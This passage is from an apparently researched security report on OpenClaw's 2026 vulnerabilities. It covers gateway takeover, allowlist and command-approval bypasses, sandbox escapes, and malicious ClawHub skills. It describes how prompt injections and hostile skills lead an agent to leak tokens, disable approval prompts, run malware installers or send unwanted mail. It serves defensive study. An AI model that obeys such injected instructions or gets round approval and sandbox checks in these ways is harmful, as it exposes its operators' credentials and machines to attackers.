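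Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes the attack known as ClawJacked, in which a malicious web page could connect to the gateway on the visitor's own computer, guess the password, and register as a trusted device without the visitor seeing anything. The attacker could then talk to the agent, read its configuration and logs, and list the other devices connected to it.

The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), attributes the attack to a combination of three weaknesses. The gateway checked the origin of connections from its own dashboard, but not of some other connections. It limited wrong password attempts, except those from the local machine. It approved some new devices from the local machine without asking the operator. Version 2026.2.25 fixed all three.

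Oasis Security presents this as a way for any website to take over an agent. The advisory calls it "serious, but conditional", because the attack worked only if the gateway used a password and the attacker guessed it. Oasis Security measured hundreds of guesses per second. At 500 per second, a page could try a million common passwords in 33 minutes, but trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about 13 years. Guessing was therefore a real danger to someone who had chosen a pet's name, but not to someone with a long random token.

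The origin check failed again two weeks later, this time for gateways behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests, verifies the user and passes the requests on. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), the gateway skipped the check for connections that came through the proxy. If a user the proxy had verified opened a malicious page, the page could connect with that user's identity and request administrator access. Version 2026.3.11 checks the origin of every browser connection, with or without a proxy.

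Proxies also make it unsafe to trust local connections. A proxy often runs on the same machine as the gateway, so requests it forwards from the internet appear to come from the loopback address. BlueBubbles, an optional add-on for iMessage, accepted any request from that address as genuine, even if the password was wrong or missing. An outsider who could reach the proxy could therefore send the agent fake messages.

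Listening only on loopback is still a sensible default because it keeps strangers from connecting to the gateway directly. It didn't protect users from these attacks because code written by an attacker can open a connection from the user's own machine.

### Where the token goes

A long random token is impractical to guess, so an attacker needs a copy. CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker get one with a single link.

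OpenClaw's dashboard runs in the operator's browser, where it stores the token it uses to connect to the gateway. If the operator opened the dashboard through a link containing an attacker's gateway address, the dashboard sent the token to the attacker. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces this flaw to three parts of the code. The first accepted the address from the link and saved it, the second connected to the saved address as soon as the page loaded, and the third included the token in the connection request. Each of these behaviors is reasonable if the address is the operator's own.

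The attacker could use the stolen token to log in to the victim's gateway if it was on the public internet. Most people ran theirs on loopback, which outsiders can't reach directly. But in January the gateway accepted WebSocket connections from any origin, so the attacker's page could use the token from inside the victim's browser. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, confirms that the attack worked on loopback-only installations for this reason.

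In many web applications, an attacker with a stolen login token can read and change the victim's data. Here the token also let the attacker change the agent's safety settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the attacker turned off the prompts that ask the operator to approve commands, moved execution out of the sandbox, and ran a command on the computer. Operators are allowed to switch off the sandbox, so the attacker didn't have to break it.

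Two security companies found the flaw independently, both using automated tools. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how an AI agent built by Ethiack found it in about 1 hour and 40 minutes on January 26, starting with only the address of a test installation. Ethiack reported it that evening, and the maintainers added a fix to the main code two days later. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release containing the fix to January 30. The dashboard now asks the operator to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it.

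Some pages confuse CVE-2026-25253 with ClawJacked, probably because both flaws let a website take over an agent on the visitor's machine. Tenable's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) even gives "ClawJacked" as the earlier flaw's name. The ClawJacked advisory has its own number, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) shows. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists the versions affected by the earlier flaw, and Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) names the people who found it.

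| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | André Baptista of Ethiack and Mav Levin of depthfirst, separately | Oasis Security |
| Affected versions | All before 2026.1.29 | All before 2026.2.25 |
| Patch date | January 30, 2026 | About February 26, 2026 |
| How the attacker gets in | The dashboard sends the token to the attacker's address | The page guesses the gateway password |
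| What the victim must do | Open a malicious link or page, having logged in to the dashboard before | Open a malicious page while the gateway uses a guessable password |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The patch date for ClawJacked is approximate because the advisory, written before the release, still listed 2026.2.24 as the newest version on February 26, the same day Oasis Security told readers to install 2026.2.25. Dataconomy names 2026.2.26 as the patched version, which conflicts with the advisory. An operator who confused ClawJacked with the earlier flaw and installed 2026.1.29 would still have been vulnerable to ClawJacked.

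The confirmation prompt fixed the dashboard, but other parts of OpenClaw also trusted addresses they shouldn't have. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a tool that let the model choose which gateway to connect to. An attacker could exploit it through an injection, with no click from the operator. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.2.14. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) reported that the setup program for remote gateways saved a discovered address without asking the operator to confirm it, and could leak credentials. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another feature that could send the gateway's credentials to an address supplied by the model, but only if the address was on the same machine.

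Suwansathit and colleagues make the flaw in the model's tool part of a chain. An attacker gets the model to call the tool with the attacker's address, receives the token, logs in to the gateway as an operator, and adds programs to the list of commands that may run. None of the individual flaws had a critical rating, but together they led from a tool call to control of the computer. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as needing no authentication, which is a little strong. The attacker first has to influence the model, and then has to reach the gateway with the stolen token, which is difficult on a loopback-only installation. (They also cite the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 at this point, although the code change they quote belongs to CVE-2026-26322.)

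A token can also leak without an attacker choosing an address. The macOS app used to put the gateway's token and password into the web address that opened the dashboard, according to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*. Web addresses tend to be saved in places such as the browser's history. The dashboard then saved the token in browser storage that scripts on the page could read.

### What a connection may do

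After checking the secret, the gateway limits the connection to certain scopes, or sets of permissions. For instance, a program that only displays the agent's status needs permission to read. Other scopes cover sending messages, approving commands and changing settings.

GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026) describes CVE-2026-22172, a flaw rated critical that let some programs give themselves administrator access to the gateway. If a program logged in with the shared token or password but had no registered device identity, the gateway accepted its claim to be an administrator. Version 2026.3.12 removes permissions (scopes) that aren't tied to a device or to the dashboard.

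An attacker needed the shared secret to exploit this flaw, so the rating may overstate the danger to an operator who had never given it to anyone else. The flaw was more serious for an operator who had given the secret to another program and expected the scopes to limit what that program could do.

In another case, the gateway correctly refused when a client that could only send messages asked directly to approve a command, but the same client could send "/approve" as a chat message. The code handling the chat command passed the approval on through an internal connection with full privileges, without checking the sender's own scopes. GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which a logged-in client could skip command approval by adding fields to its request that OpenClaw meant for internal use.

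### Changeable names on the channel allowlists

Each channel has an adapter, the code that checks a message's sender against the allowlist, and the result depends on which identifier it compares. Telegram, for example, gives each account a permanent number. A user can also choose a username and later change it or give it up, after which someone else can claim it.

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted usernames on its list of approved senders. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) warns that an operator who had listed a friend's username could unintentionally give access to the next person to take that username. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service for organizations, was easier to exploit because it accepted display names. If "alice" was on the list, any user of that Nextcloud server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

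OpenClaw's developers had deliberately allowed Telegram usernames on the allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues found an automated test confirming that usernames worked there. When the developers fixed this in 2026.2.14, they reversed the test's expected result, so it now confirms that usernames do not work. They also added a repair tool that tries to convert usernames in old settings to numeric IDs, because the change would otherwise have locked out people whom operators had meant to allow.

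Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February sample involve this mistake, and they cover about a dozen of the 15 messaging platforms. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to developers writing each adapter separately, following the conventions of its messaging service, with no shared code for identifying a sender. Each developer had to decide which field to trust, and many chose the human-readable one.

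After the Telegram fix, the same error turned up in other messaging connections. GitLab's *GHSA-j4xf-96qf-rx69* (2026) reported it in March for Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* lists the Slack fix in version 2026.5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) lists the Discord fix in 2026.5.7. The Matrix adapter had to be fixed twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes the first fix, in version 2026.2.2. Before that fix, the adapter accepted display names and ignored which server an account belonged to, so an "alice" on one server could pass for an "alice" on another. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) again reported that display names could match the Matrix allowlist.

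Some of the later cases were harder to spot. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains that an adapter could check permanent identifiers on every message and still be vulnerable, because it converted the names on the allowlist into identifiers when it started. An attacker who took a listed name before a restart would get their own identifier onto the list and then pass every check. Vulners' *GHSA-F5MF-3R52-R83W OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* describes a similar flaw in an adapter for the Vietnamese app Zalo, which identified permitted groups by name, so another group with the same name could qualify.

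The researchers who reported these later findings used an analysis tool called agentgg, which turns past advisories into searches for similar code. One search, based on the earlier identity mistake, flagged the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reported the repeated mistake on June 8, almost four months after the Telegram fix. The maintainers could presumably have run a similar search in February.

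Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 of the early bypasses. This is plausible, but the function would also have to control how names enter the allowlist, or the startup error would remain. In March, OpenClaw introduced something similar for one feature, the rules that give different senders access to different tools. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026), the operator now has to label an entry in these rules as an identifier, a phone number, a username or a name. The separate allowlists in the Slack and Discord adapters still accepted display names until May.

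Permanent identifiers help only if the message really came from the chat service. Many services deliver messages through a webhook, a web address on the operator's side where the service sends each new message. Anyone who can reach that address can send data to it, so the adapter should verify a signature or a shared secret. In one optional Telegram mode, OpenClaw skipped this check if the operator hadn't set a secret, so an attacker could forge a message with any sender's permanent number. The adapter for the phone service Twilio had an option to skip the signature check, which the documentation described only as "less secure".

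To exploit these identity errors, an attacker usually needs some existing access, such as membership in the same Slack workspace, and a good guess at a name on the list. In a company with thousands of employees, many people meet both conditions. Operators still want to use names because they are much easier to enter and recognize than long identifiers. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, Slack operators can turn name matching back on through a setting whose name labels it as dangerous.

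## Command approval and sandboxing

Two safeguards can protect an operator's computer from commands that a model asks to run. A command check decides whether a command may run, and a sandbox limits what it can reach while it runs. OpenClaw has both, but neither is on by default. Most of the flaws below therefore affected careful operators who had turned on a safeguard and were relying on it.

### How OpenClaw checks a command

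Suppose an operator has switched the check on, and the model asks to search a log file for the word "error". The tool call reaches the local execution process, which handles it in four steps. (Suwansathit and colleagues count three, because they treat the first two as one.)

1. OpenClaw parses the command, which means splitting its text into programs and arguments. One line can contain several commands, such as a search whose output goes to a second program for sorting, and each of them has to pass.
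2. It compares each program with the allowlist. A few simple text filters, known as "safe bins", pass without an entry. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced* gives the example of `cut`, which picks out parts of each line of text. Such a program may work only on text that another command hands it, and OpenClaw refuses arguments that look like file names.
3. If a program isn't on the list, OpenClaw looks for an earlier approval or asks the operator, who can allow the command once or permanently. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the operator can also have it ask about every command, or about none.
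4. OpenClaw runs the command, inside a sandbox if the operator has set one up.

The third step needs a person to answer the prompt. If OpenClaw can't show a required prompt to anyone, it refuses the command unless the operator has chosen otherwise. A scheduled job can therefore fail because of one unfamiliar program. An operator can also let a model review commands automatically. Since *v2026.8.1* (known as 2.0), OpenClaw sends a command to a person if that review fails or gives an ambiguous result.

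OpenClaw's rules for command approval are in two places, its main configuration and a separate file on the machine that runs the commands. OpenClaw skips approval prompts only if both are permissive. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this combination "YOLO mode" and lists it as the default.

### Why the text of a command is weak evidence

OpenClaw checks the text of a command before it runs. The shell, the program that interprets command lines, then parses the same text by its own rules, and the programs it starts have further rules for their arguments. An allowlist works only if OpenClaw interprets the command the same way as the shell and those programs. Between February 22 and 24, 2026, the maintainers patched three flaws in which OpenClaw's interpretation differed from theirs.

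One flaw was in how OpenClaw's parser handled line breaks. The shell removes certain line breaks and joins the text on either side, but the parser did not, so it could miss a second command hidden across the break.

Another flaw involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many common tools and runs the one named in its first argument. If an operator permanently approved a command that used BusyBox's built-in shell, OpenClaw recorded the approval under the name BusyBox. Any later command could then run through that shell without an approval prompt.

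The last of the three came from abbreviations. Many Unix programs accept a shortened form of a long option, provided it is unambiguous. OpenClaw had forbidden a risky option of the `sort` program but checked only for the option's full name.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by examining its text. They recommend a check that interprets a command the way the shell will. This is sensible, but the three concrete steps they list are fixes the maintainers had already made. Even a better check would only approximate the shell's behavior, and it would also have to keep up with every program on the allowlist.

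The later fixes support this doubt. In April the maintainers patched a flaw involving heredocs, which are blocks of text embedded in a command. GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026) explains that the shell could expand parts of such a block into something else, so the command an operator had approved looked safer than the one that ran. The same fix also blocked another trick that used joined lines. In August the change list for 2.0 included new approval requirements for cases closely related to the three February flaws: words with escaped line breaks, abbreviated options that pass code to an interpreter, and commands hidden behind wrapper programs.

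Some of the newer rules are more promising because they don't depend on OpenClaw correctly interpreting the command. If it can't identify the command inside a wrapper, it prompts a person for approval. An optional strict mode also requires approval for code passed directly to an interpreter such as Python, and won't save that approval permanently. This matters because an interpreter can do nearly anything, so an allowlist entry for Python permits far more than it appears to. However, these rules create more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

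An allowlist can still catch a model's mistakes and cruder prompt injections. It is much weaker against an attacker with time to search their own copy of OpenClaw for a command that the allowlist checker and the shell parse differently.

### The container and its openings

A sandbox limits what a command can access without having to interpret it. OpenClaw usually builds one from a container, a group of processes whose view of files, the network and other programs is restricted by the operating system. If the allowlist wrongly permits a harmful command, the command can damage only what is inside the container, unless it escapes.

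OpenClaw offers three modes: no sandbox, a sandbox for every session, or a sandbox for every session except the operator's main chat. The third mode is reasonable for direct injection, where group chats are riskier than the operator's own messages, but it doesn't protect against a malicious email that the agent reads during the main chat. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container.

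According to OpenClaw, sandboxing uses Docker, a widely used container program, unless the operator chooses another type. By default, commands in the container have no network access, can't change its system files, and run without administrator rights. The gateway and any tool the operator has marked as "elevated" run outside the sandbox.

A container needs some access to outside files to be useful, so operators share folders with it. OpenClaw originally passed these sharing settings to Docker without checking them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how an attacker who influenced the settings, perhaps through a malicious plugin, could share Docker's control connection with the container. A command inside the container could then use that connection to start another container with access to the whole machine. They conclude that, until the fix, the isolation came from Docker's defaults rather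 than from anything OpenClaw enforced.

The maintainers added a 208-line module that blocks a list of dangerous locations. OpenClaw now checks each shared folder twice, before and after following any links in its path. Operators can share folders outside the usual permitted areas, but they can't turn off the list of blocked locations.

### Claw Chain

A program may check that a path lies inside a shared folder and still write outside it. If an attacker replaces part of the path with a symbolic link (a file that redirects programs to another location) after the check but before the write, the data goes wherever the link points. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

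*Claw Chain*, published by the data-security company Cyera on May 15, 2026, describes two such races and two other flaws that an attacker could combine with them. The races were in OpenClaw's connection to OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox system that operators can use instead of Docker.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What the attacker needed | Cyera's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | A write could land outside the shared folder | Code running in an OpenShell sandbox | 9.6 |
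| CVE-2026-44113 | A read could return files from outside the shared folder | Code running in an OpenShell sandbox | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | A heredoc could reveal passwords and keys held in environment variables | A way to submit a command that the allowlist accepts | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | A program could claim to act for the owner | A program on the same machine with a valid access token | 7.8 |

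The attack starts when a prompt injection, a malicious plugin or some other hostile input gets code running inside the sandbox. The attacker then uses the read race and the heredoc flaw to collect credentials. CVE-2026-44118 gives the attacker the same control as the owner over the gateway's settings and scheduled tasks, and the attacker can use the write race to plant a backdoor on the host.

CVE-2026-44118 resembles the gateway flaws more than the sandbox flaws. It affected a local connection for MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to tools. A program using this connection stated in its request whether it was acting for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted this claim without verifying it. According to OpenClaw's advisory, the software now issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners, and uses only the token to determine whether a request comes from the owner.

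Cyera reported the flaws in April and dates the patches to April 23. Version 2026.4.22 includes all four fixes. GitHub published the advisories for the write race and the heredoc flaw in its database on May 4. Operators therefore had at least 11 days to update before those details became public, and about three weeks before Cyera published its report.

Cyera calls for urgent action and cites scans that found between 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers on the public internet. Those counts are a poor guide to how many people Claw Chain endangered, because the full chain worked only on installations that used OpenShell, a plugin that an operator has to install and select. Exposed servers without OpenShell were safe from both race conditions. A server that used it was vulnerable through an email even if it wasn't on the public internet. On a machine without any sandbox, however, the attacker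 has no boundary to escape, and the foothold alone gives access to most of what the chain was built to reach.

The severity scores for the write race disagree by a wide margin:

- OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), which reproduces the GitHub advisory, has 5.3, or moderate.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-44112 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, listed 6.0 on May 6, using version 4.0 of the scale.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, had 9.6 on version 3 and 8.4 on version 4.0 by May 13.

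Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38245* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the 9.6 score: the attack is easy to carry out, its effects extend beyond the vulnerable component, and it can put the system out of action. The 5.3 score is based on the opposite assumptions. The attack does seem difficult, because the attacker has to get the timing right, although an agent that writes files all day offers many chances. But its effects do extend beyond the vulnerable component, since the purpose of a sandbox escape is to affect what lies outside the sandbox. Changing only that assumption in the 5.3 score raises it to 6.3 under the CVSS formula.

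OpenClaw says it fixed the read race by opening the file first, without following links where the operating system supports this, and then checking that the opened file is inside the shared folder. An attacker who swaps the path after this check gains nothing, because OpenClaw already has the right file open.

Other parts of OpenClaw still have the gap. According to the notes for 2.0, its general protection against symbolic links checks a path before using it, which gives an attacker a short time to change the path. The connection to sandboxes also had flaws before Cyera's report. GCVE's *GHSA-42mx-vp8m-j7qh* (2026), published on April 7, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw copied files back from OpenShell, and OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* records another escape through copied files and symbolic links. The owner check also failed again. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) reported that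 a non-owner could use the local MCP connection to skip rules reserved for the owner.

All the file flaws were in the code that moved files between the sandbox and the host, which can be vulnerable even when the sandbox itself is strong. The maintainers fixed the Claw Chain races in OpenClaw without changing OpenShell.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

An approval has the same weakness as a file check, because time passes between the decision and the action. After an operator approves a command on their phone but before the command runs, another program may edit the script that the command starts, or the operator may cancel the task.

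OpenClaw 2026.8.1 ties an approval more closely to what the operator saw. All the operator's devices share one record of each request, and the first valid answer settles it. Stopping a task cancels its open requests. When an operator approves a command for repeated use, OpenClaw can limit the approval to the exact arguments and the folder where the command runs. If the command starts a script, OpenClaw first compares the script's contents with what the operator reviewed. The comparison doesn't cover the interpreter or other code the script loads, so an approved script can still behave differently after one of its libraries changes.

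An operator can give a scheduled job standing approval for one exact command, so that a nightly backup, for example, doesn't need a new approval each time. The operator can see how often the job has used the approval and can withdraw it. Withdrawal takes effect the next time the job tries to start the command.

The release also makes OpenClaw recheck permissions that it used to carry over. Removing a device, or pairing it again, now ends its old access. Each session can have one of four levels of access, from read-only to full, and only administrators can grant the highest. Instructions for a single turn can tighten the session's limits but not loosen them. None of this applies to existing sessions until someone chooses a level for them, so installing the update alone leaves their old permissions in place.

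OpenClaw 2.0 introduces a local secret store for passwords and access keys, with two kinds of entry. Commands can read the first kind, so they can also print it or send it somewhere. The second kind is "protected". The model never sees a protected value, so an injection can't make the model reveal it. OpenClaw inserts the value into a web request only if the operator has approved the destination.

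This protection covers encrypted web requests from commands that run on the gateway's machine and respect its proxy settings. It doesn't cover commands in containers, so an operator who follows the usual advice and moves commands into a sandbox loses the safest way to give them a password.

### Shared sessions

*The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists shared cloud sessions among the main additions. Several people can take turns working with one agent in the same conversation, and the agent keeps the context. OpenClaw was designed around one trusted operator, but in a shared session a colleague's message can steer an agent that holds someone else's credentials.

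OpenClaw added optional roles that limit what each participant may do. Administrators can also require a sandbox for guests. OpenClaw then gives each guest a separate sandbox in new sessions, and any workspace that guests share is read-only. But sessions started by a guest's session don't get the same separation. Even with these roles, the project advises people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

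That advice became more pressing the following month, when OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* changed the defaults for certain settings. If an operator has left them blank on a gateway with several agents, an agent with the relevant tools can now read and search the other agents' conversations, including those of other users. The release notes include a warning about this near the top, but installing the update still increased sharing for operators who had never touched the settings.

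### The objections to the defaults

The Register's headline about OpenClaw 2.0 called the project's security a slow-burning dumpster fire. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), The Register's two objections were that the sandbox is off by default and that the new store doesn't encrypt secrets on disk. OpenClaw confirms both points. The release began with goals other than security. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that the team had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and that the community manager titled the announcement "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally".

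The project leaves the sandbox off by default because it considers OpenClaw a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Companies that want stricter behavior have to configure it, and OpenClaw provides one command that shows where commands will run and another that reports risky settings. There is also a practical argument for the default. People install OpenClaw to tidy their folders, update their programs and control their own machine, and a container without a network connection can do very little of that. If the sandbox were on, many users would run into repeated failures on the first day and turn it off permanently.

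The argument is weak because it concerns only the person giving orders, and a trustworthy operator can still receive email from strangers. OpenClaw's advisories treat the model as untrusted for this reason, yet the default lets the model run any command with the operator's full access. OpenClaw also has a compromise mode that sandboxes everything except the main chat. Making that mode the default would at least have separated group chats from the host.

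OpenClaw gives no comparable reason for leaving the secrets unencrypted, and says their safety depends on the file permissions of its data folder. Encryption would help less than the objection suggests, because the gateway has to start by itself after a power cut. It therefore needs the decryption key without anyone typing it in, and a key stored on the same disk protects little. Encryption would still help if someone copied the data folder into a poorly secured backup, as long as the key was stored elsewhere. Operators can already get that separation by keeping their secrets in 1Password or HashiCorp's Vault, two password-management systems that OpenClaw can query.

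The two defaults are worse together than either is alone. When the sandbox is off, commands run under the same account as the gateway, so file permissions block other users of the computer but not these commands. An injected command should therefore be able to read a protected password from the disk, even though the password never enters the model's context.

According to OpenClaw's documentation from May and June 2026, the sandbox was off by default and commands ran on the host without approval prompts. The documentation from early September, after the release of version 2.0, described the same defaults.

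### Designs that isolate by default

NanoClaw runs its agents in containers from the first launch, so an operator has to decide what to let into them. OpenClaw's Docker mode uses much the same technology, but users have to turn it on. People who never open the settings, probably the majority, therefore get a sandbox with NanoClaw but not with OpenClaw.

Designs also differ in what runs inside the sandbox. OpenClaw keeps its gateway outside and can run commands inside. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw, including the gateway and plugins, inside an OpenShell sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers consider this unnecessary because OpenClaw can send its commands to OpenShell directly.

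Sandboxing the whole agent and sandboxing only its commands protect against different failures. If the whole agent is in the sandbox, a malicious plugin or a stolen gateway token gives an attacker access only to what the sandbox contains. But that includes OpenClaw's credentials, which any command the model runs could then reach unless a further barrier separates them. If only the commands are in the sandbox, a hijacked command can't read the gateway's credentials or edit its settings, but a flaw in the gateway exposes the host. The gateway has had more published flaws than any other part of OpenClaw, which favors sandboxing it. An operator can also do both, though this makes installation more complicated.

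OpenClaw's most thorough separation is its "cloud worker" option, in which the agent codes on a rented machine that exists only for that job. The machine can send the gateway only certain kinds of request. Its credentials expire after ten minutes, and it has no lasting keys for GitHub, the cloud provider or the model. The gateway relays the machine's calls to the model and keeps the permanent record of the conversation. An attacker who took over the machine would get the code the agent was working on and could use the credentials until they expired.

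### What isolation cannot stop

The malicious invoice email would work just as well against an agent in a perfectly isolated container. The mail tool needs access to the mail provider regardless of what commands in the container can reach, so the agent can send the accountant's message without escaping the sandbox.

Protected credentials have the same limit. They stop an attacker from learning the mail password and using it elsewhere, but the agent can still use the password at the approved destination to send the wrong message. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation needed only access to a booking site and its user's account, so any sandbox that allowed it to book a class would also have allowed the cancellation.

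Limiting the agent's access helps here. An agent that only summarizes mail can use an account that has no permission to send, and the notes for 2.0 list a guide to setting up such a restricted Gmail reader. The injection might still leak text another way, for instance by having the agent open a web address that contains it, so the operator would have to restrict browsing as well.

If an agent must send mail, the remaining safeguard is to have a person approve each message. This works if the prompt shows the recipient and the full text, and if the operator reads them. An operator who wants mail answered overnight has to choose in advance which messages the agent can send without approval, such as replies to people already in the address book. The accountant's message to an unknown address would then wait until morning.

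## Skills and services built by the community

Operators extend a personal agent mainly by installing skills, many of them written by strangers. The agent treats a loaded skill's instructions much like the operator's own, so a malicious author doesn't need to trick the agent once the operator has installed the skill.

### How a skill reaches the model

The main file in a skill's folder is SKILL.md. It begins with the skill's name, a short description and a list of what the skill needs, such as other programs or access keys. The instructions follow in ordinary language.

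To publish a skill on ClawHub, the author logs in with a GitHub account and uploads the skill's folder with one command. Each upload creates a new version that nobody can edit, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. ClawHub runs automated checks on each version and shows the results on a public page, along with the files, the owner's name, and the number of downloads and stars.

Operators find skills by searching the site. Agents can also come across skills on their own, for instance while reading a forum, as Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Context Matters* (2026). A command installs the skill, and OpenClaw records where it came from so that updates come from the same listing.

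*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads an installed skill's full text into the model's context only when the skill's description seems useful for the task at hand. Once loaded, the skill's instructions can lead the agent to read files, run commands or send messages. An attacker therefore has good reason to give a malicious skill a description that suits many tasks.

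Many skills contain no program, though estimates differ widely. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found code files in 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May 2026. Holzbauer and colleagues had found scripts in 44% of 16,755 ClawHub skills in March. The registry's growth can't easily explain the difference, because the number of skills with code would have fallen from about 7,400 to about 6,700. The two teams probably counted different kinds of files.

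### Harm without malicious code

Programmers download packages of reusable code from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). To steal a password, a package must contain code that reads the password and sends it somewhere, and a scanner can look for that code. A skill can instead include a sentence asking the agent to send the password, because the agent already has tools to read files and send messages and is logged in to the operator's accounts.

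Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called money-radar that did its harm almost entirely through instructions. It offered advice on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the author's website before answering any question, and to use the links in that list, which earned the author a commission.

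A malware scanner has little to detect here. Money-radar was deceptive because its users thought they were getting impartial advice, whereas a bank could reasonably publish a skill that recommends its own products. The author could also change the list at any time without publishing a new version. ClawHub's rule against editing versions gave no protection, because the advice changed while the text a reviewer had approved stayed the same.

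Packages from npm and PyPI normally run with all the permissions of the person who installs them, and attackers have long used both registries to steal credentials. Unit 42 therefore draws too strong a contrast between skills and conventional malware, which language runtimes and containers often restrict. A more useful difference is that the text of a skill doesn't determine what it can do. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that the same skill can have different powers on different installations. An instruction to forward mail is harmless if the agent has no mail account, so a registry can't fully judge a skill without knowing who will install it.

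### The campaigns of early 2026

Security researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between January 27 and February 1, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). At about the same time, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi published its results in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

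The ClawHavoc skills had plausible names and professional documentation. In a section headed "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill needed another program to work. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside, containing a program that recorded keystrokes. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site and a command to paste into their terminal. That command downloaded the Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. AMOS collects saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. (The Hacker News (2026) describes all 335 skills as AMOS installers, which leaves out the Windows program.)

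Koi describes a person reading the prerequisites and pasting the command, while Unit 42 describes the agent doing this. Both are possible, and an agent that runs commands without approval could install the malware before its operator has read anything.

The attackers published the kinds of skills that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, including misspellings such as "cllawhub". Another 28 were disguised as automatic updaters. According to Unit 42, some fake updaters also created a scheduled job that kept contacting the attacker's server after the operator had deleted the skill.

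Six of the 341 skills used other methods. Two were working tools for Polymarket, a betting site, with one malicious line among hundreds of legitimate ones. The line ran whenever someone searched for a market and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Three listed a fake login program as a prerequisite. The last claimed to report the weather but sent the agent's file of access keys to an outside address.

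Later counts range from 0.3% of ClawHub to nearly half of it, mostly because they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 1 | ThaiCERT | Not given | More than 230 | Harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub |
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Skills that Koi judged malicious |
| February 16 | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) | The same, after further scanning |
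| March | Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's scan results | 46.8% | Skills that ClawHub's scanners reported as suspicious |
| May 31 | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Listed skills with ClawHub's verdict "malicious" |
| May 31 | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | Listed skills with ClawHub's verdict "suspicious" |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because ClawHub grew even faster. Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender, which estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads.

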